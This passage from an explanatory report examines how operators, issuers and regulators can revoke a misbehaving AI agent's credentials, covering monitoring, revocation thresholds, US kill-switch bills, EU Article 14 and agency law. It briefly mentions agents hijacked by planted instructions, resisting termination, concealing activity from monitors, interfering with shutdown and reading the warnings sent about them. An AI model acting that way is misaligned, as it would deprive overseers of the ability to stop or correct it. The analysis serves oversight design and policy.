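| State | A regulator or a court | Usually nothing directly; it orders another party to act | Access that parties beyond its jurisdiction control |

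A payment needs several of these parties to agree, so any one of them can block it, and restarting it takes all of them. This makes it easy to stop a payment in an emergency, but it also lets the most cautious party block payments the others would allow. Suppose the payment service refuses the agent because an order is ten times the usual size. The finance manager knows that the lamps are for a new building, but she can't overrule the service, so she has to persuade it despite its worry about its own fraud losses.

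The conflict is harder to resolve when the agent is part of someone else's software. IT Brew asks who gets to shut it off, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. Suppose the vendor of an accounting package runs the purchasing agent for 3,000 customers and finds a planted instruction in a template they all share. The vendor wants to stop every copy immediately, but one customer's chief information officer has salaries going out through the same software that afternoon. Both have a fair claim, and whoever controls the switch will decide. A contract could settle this beforehand, for instance by letting the vendor suspend the agent for an hour without asking the customer.

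A company also has to decide which of its staff can revoke credentials. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* describes controls that the code-hosting company introduced in August 2026. Owners, administrators and members with a particular permission for managing credentials can use them. With that permission, the security employee on the night shift can revoke a token while the finance manager is on a flight.

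### Noticing the problem and finding the right agent

The party that can revoke an agent's credentials often lacks the evidence that would justify doing so. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to order forty lamps and it orders four hundred. The payment service sees the order but doesn't know he asked for forty, and the manager doesn't see the order. The company that runs the model may have both the request and the order in the text it processes, but it has no particular reason to look at this customer's text.

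Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, a cybersecurity company, suggests in IT Brew that companies send agents' calls through a gateway and watch for spikes in call rates, unusually large downloads and repeated refusals. Monitoring for these signs would probably catch an agent copying a customer database, but it would miss the lamp order, which is one call of ordinary size. To catch that order, the gateway would have to compare it with the original request or apply a spending limit.

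An alarm is also weaker evidence than it looks if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that one agent in a thousand misbehaves on a given day, and that a monitor flags 90 percent of those agents and 1 percent of the others. Among 100,000 agents, it would rightly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8 percent of the flagged agents would be misbehaving.

People can investigate the flagged agents only slowly. *Law at the Speed of AI* draws on the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who also worked on *IDs for AI Systems*. Kolt expects monitoring highly capable agents to be costly given their speed and scale, and concludes that human oversight isn't an adequate solution by itself. Other AI agents could monitor them, but those agents carry the same risks, and detecting a problem doesn't stop it.

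Someone then has to work out which agent is responsible. The name in a request proves little, because an attacker can copy it, as Chan and colleagues point out. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, tells IT Brew that companies should list all their agents and assign each workload an identity. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga says in Cybernews that a security team also has to prove afterwards what the agent did. That proof matters if the operator disputes the revocation or a supplier wants to be paid.

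How much attribution is necessary depends on its purpose. To cancel a token, an issuer needs to know only that someone is misusing it, which is why Hugging Face could lock out its intruders in July 2026 before anyone had traced them to OpenAI. Recovering the losses, or keeping the operator from registering the agent again, requires knowing who is behind it. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission was entitled to.

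### How strong the evidence has to be

Revoking an innocent agent's credentials has a cost, and so does leaving a harmful agent alone. A simple rule, which is only an illustration, weighs one against the other:

revoke when *p* × *f* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent is doing wrong, *H* is the harm it would still do, *f* is the share of that harm that revocation would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping an innocent agent. The left side is the harm that revocation prevents on average, and the right side is the average cost of a mistake. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

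*p* > *C* / (*C* + *f* × *H*)

Suppose *H* is $1,000,000 and *C* is $20,000. If revocation would prevent half of the remaining harm, the threshold is about 4 percent. If it would prevent only a twentieth, because sub-agents and queued jobs would keep running, the threshold is about 29 percent. An agent flagged by the monitor has an 8 percent chance of misbehaving, so it should lose its credentials in the first case and keep them in the second.

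An operator who expects revocation to prevent little therefore needs stronger evidence to revoke, and should also look for a better way to stop the agent.

The rule compares revoking now with not revoking at all, but an operator can also investigate first. Suppose *p* is 10 percent, *f* is 0.5, and the harm would build up evenly over ten hours. An hour's investigation that settles the question allows a tenth of the preventable harm, which costs $5,000 on average. But it saves an average of $18,000 by avoiding the risk of stopping an innocent agent, so investigating first is better. If the operator can suspend the agent for that hour at a cost of $1,000, suspending it during the investigation is better still. If the agent's next call could delete a database, there may not be time to investigate first.

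The calculation does not account for who bears the losses. If the company's agent is attacking strangers, they suffer most of the harm, while the company bears the whole loss from stopping the agent by mistake. With *f* at 0.5, a company that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm would wait until it was 29 percent sure, instead of 4 percent, before stopping the agent.

Making the operator liable for the harm would correct this. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues from existing negligence law that published incidents have made such harm foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. Courts may not accept this argument, because most of the cases it relies on are older than AI agents. The paper also reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards and monitoring, so courts may soon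 have to consider a similar argument.

### Revoking less

An operator can act on weaker evidence when a mistake would do less harm, and revoking fewer credentials is one way to limit that harm. GitHub's emergency controls used to apply to all of a user's credentials. Since August, administrators have been able to apply them to a single type, such as personal access tokens or SSH keys (key pairs that developers use to log in without a password), for one user or a whole organisation.

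Administrators can also either delete the credentials or withdraw only the authorisation that lets those credentials through the company's single sign-on system. GitHub records each action in an audit log and emails the people affected.

If narrowing the revocation reduces *C* from $20,000 to $2,000, the threshold for *p* falls to about 4 percent even when *f* is only 0.05. But a narrow revocation may fail to stop the agent. If the coding agent has both a personal access token and an SSH key, deleting the developer's tokens leaves the key working, so the agent can go on uploading. It may also cut off her other programs, because it deletes all her personal access tokens, not just the agent's. Sherlock's advice to give each agent an identity separate from the person who launched it would help with this.

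The emails are usually good practice, since people need to know why their programs have stopped. But an agent that can read the developer's inbox can also read the warning.

### Alarms that someone sets off on purpose

If an alarm automatically revokes an agent's access, anyone who can trigger the alarm can shut the agent down. A competitor of the supplier could hide a crude hijacking instruction on a page the purchasing agent reads. The agent might ignore the instruction, but the detector would still report an injection. Someone could also send the payment service a flood of malformed requests under the name `purchasing-07`.

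A safeguard against token theft can also let a person revoke an agent's access. An issuer may cancel that access when someone presents a refresh token that has already been used, because reuse suggests that the token was copied. If the issuer doesn't also require the program to prove its identity, a person who holds a used token could end the agent's access by presenting it deliberately, even though the token would no longer give that person access.

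Services can guard against false reports by acting automatically only on evidence that an outsider can't easily produce, such as a harmful request signed with the agent's own key. They can also limit the automatic response to a short suspension that a person must confirm. But a strict standard of proof can keep services from acting on true reports. A small forum may be right that an agent is flooding it with spam, yet have no signed requests to show.

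The power to revoke is also a target for attackers. GitHub's API lets programs revoke credentials in bulk. This saves time in an emergency, but an intruder who has stolen an administrator's credential might use it to lock out every developer in the company. The audit log would record the revocations but would not restore the developers' access.

### The power of issuers

A large issuer may manage credentials for thousands of companies' agents. If it also sells its own purchasing agent, it has a commercial reason to find fault with competing ones. Its decision to revoke a competitor's credentials might be honest, but an outsider would struggle to tell, especially if the issuer gives no reason.

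*Law at the Speed of AI* warns of a related kind of dependence, in which a foreign vendor holds the records of who authorised the agents acting in a country. The vendor owes that country's citizens little beyond what its licence terms and statute require. The paper proposes a state-run or state-accredited registry whose operator has duties of independence, accuracy and confidentiality. This would deal with the vendor's commercial motive but concentrate the power further. If businesses admit only registered agents, one wrong entry could shut an agent out of most of the economy. The paper leaves open how the registry should be governed.

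An appeal is the obvious protection, and its timing matters. Under the paper's design, the contract between two companies can set notice and remedy periods that must end before revocation takes effect. That seems fair to a supplier whose agent has missed a delivery target, but a hijacked agent could keep working throughout a five-day notice period. The contract should let either side suspend the agent immediately and hear the objection afterwards. The paper's design partly allows for this, since a company can narrow an agent's scope where ending its authority would cause serious loss.

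Someone other than the agent's operator may need to appeal. If 100 branches share a key and the issuer cancels it because one of them did something wrong, the other 99 have the strongest grounds for appeal.

### What identifying agents costs in privacy

Better attribution requires more information about agents, much of which is also information about people. Chan and colleagues' proposed IDs could include the user's identity, checked the way banks check new customers. They think this might be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as when an agent is connected to critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only government authorities should see it. An agent's instructions raise the same difficulty, because they may show that someone has tampered with the agent but may also contain the user's private information.

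An ID can hide some of its contents from some readers, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who legitimately receives a user's identity can still pass it on, deliberately or through a data breach. Someone also has to decide how long to keep IDs after an agent has stopped. An investigator would want them kept for years, but a user might object to such a long-lived record of everything their agent did.

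Revocation requires very little information about an agent's operator, since a service can refuse `purchasing-07` without knowing whose agent it is. The operator's name is needed only when someone seeks compensation, hears an appeal or tries to keep a banned operator out. A third party could therefore hold the name separately and release it for those purposes, though people would have to trust that party.

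### Laws that would require an off switch

In 2026, American legislators proposed several laws on stopping AI. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It was introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. News reports linked the bill to the Hugging Face attack, but Lieu's copy of the text is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

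#### The House bill

The bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions annually. A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

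- stop the model from processing requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that nobody intended. The order must be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would get no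 direct access to the company's servers. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack grew out of an internal test, so the bill might not have covered it.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This is reasonable for emergencies, but the bill gives the right of appeal only to the company that receives the order, not to a customer whose account the company suspends.

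The bill's most relevant power over the purchasing agent is ending access to the model. The agent's payment token would still be valid, and the noon order would stay in the supplier's queue.

Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as under deliberation. Its prospects for 2026 looked poor by September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections. Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) called the period for action before the elections "essentially shut".

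#### The Senate bill

In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which he said would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that companies, not the government, would decide when to use the switch. This is the main difference from the House bill, and it leaves the decision with the party that loses revenue from a shutdown.

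On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, warning that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The objection blocked unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that there was no timetable for a vote.

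Two other proposals deal with earlier parts of the problem. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which WLRN says two House members announced on 9 September, would help with attribution by having the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

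#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to override its output and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that buys lamps is probably in neither group.

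Revoking an agent's credentials, like ending its process, can leave a database migration half finished. A developer who offered revocation as the only stop procedure might therefore fail to comply with Article 14, which calls for the system to halt in a "safe state".

| Measure | What people must be able to stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| House bill | The model's processing, access to it, and the whole system | The company, or the Secretary after an incident |
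| Senate bill | An advanced AI model; Kennedy's description leaves open whether ending access would be enough | The company |
| Article 14 | The high-risk system while it is in use | The person overseeing it |

None of the three specifically requires the payment service or its issuer to cancel an agent's token.

### When revocation doesn't release the company

The company may have to pay for lamps even if the revocation works perfectly. In the law of agency, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. The permission the principal has given is the agent's actual authority. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Withdrawing the permission ends actual authority, but apparent authority can last until that belief stops being reasonable, most obviously when the third party learns of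 the withdrawal.

*Law at the Speed of AI* cites the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law and *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. Nunn had led a trader to believe that Mrs Nunn could buy goods on her husband's account. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but she kept buying. The trader didn't know about the insanity, and the court held Nunn liable for the purchases.

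The paper applies this rule to AI agents. Suppose the supplier has accepted the purchasing agent's emailed orders for years, and the company has always paid. The finance manager withdraws the approval at 10:20, and the payment service refuses the agent from 10:25. At 11:00 the agent emails an order on thirty days' credit, and the supplier, which doesn't know about the withdrawal, sends the lamps. The company telephones the supplier at 15:00 to tell it. The exposure window at the payment service was five minutes, but the company's legal exposure to the supplier lasted four hours and forty minutes.

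The company could argue that the supplier should have questioned an order for four hundred lamps if the agent had only ever ordered forty at a time. A court might also treat software differently, since an AI agent isn't a legal person and the authorities the paper cites for this rule are about human agents. But the company would be unwise to rely on that second argument. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision that the paper also cites, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

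If the company tells the supplier at 10:20 that the agent may no longer buy, the supplier knows that the agent's authority has ended. It can't safely accept an order at 10:45 just because the agent's login still works.

A principal may hesitate to withdraw an agent's authority at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Kolt's observations that terminating an agent can be costly or impractical in high-stakes settings, that the agent may resist, and that people may have to stop each of its sub-agents separately. The paper proposes invalidating every credential derived from the agent's own, which deals with resistance and sub-agents at services that check those credentials. A business that depends on the agent would still bear the cost of losing it, and for that problem the paper instead proposes narrower scope and agreed notice periods.

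### Could a registry entry serve as notice?

Telephoning suppliers to tell them that an agent's authority has been revoked is slow when the agent deals with hundreds of businesses. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system in which each company runs a checkpoint that tests an agent's legal authority before every act. When a company revokes an agent's authority, the system sends the revocation to the other companies' checkpoints and then records it in a public registry. The companies' contracts can provide that the revocation counts as notice from the moment it is recorded.

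The claim is plausible between companies that have signed such a contract. They can agree on what counts as notice and who bears the loss in the meantime. A supplier that has promised to check the agent's authority, and goes ahead after the check fails, will find it hard to argue that it reasonably relied on that authority. Timestamps for the revocation, its arrival and each refusal would also give a court better evidence than people's memories of a telephone call.

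However, the registry entry comes after the message to the checkpoints, so a business that checks only the registry may briefly see a revoked agent as active. A checkpoint that is out of contact may also receive the message late. If notice counts from the time of the entry, a supplier with a broken connection is legally treated as knowing about the revocation, even though it had no practical way to find out. If notice counts only when the message arrives, the company bears the risk until then. The contract can only decide which side bears the loss.

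The registry's timestamps also have to be trustworthy. Suppose the agent agrees to buy lamps at $45 each, and the price falls to $30 an hour later. If the company could backdate an entry, it would be tempted to escape the purchase by falsely recording that it had revoked the agent's authority before the agreement.

The claim is much weaker for businesses outside any such contract. A small supplier that has never heard of the registry has no obvious duty to consult it. The paper accepts that whether an entry gives these businesses notice depends on legislation. It suggests that companies could instead agree to tell one another about revocations, or write contracts in which a revocation under one triggers a duty to notify under another. These arrangements would still miss any business that nobody thought to include. The design has also had little testing, since the paper lists empirical validation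 among its open questions.

For now, the person who revokes the purchasing agent's token should also write to every supplier that has taken orders from it, and ask each one to confirm that it has read the message. The agent's old invoices are a good source of supplier names.
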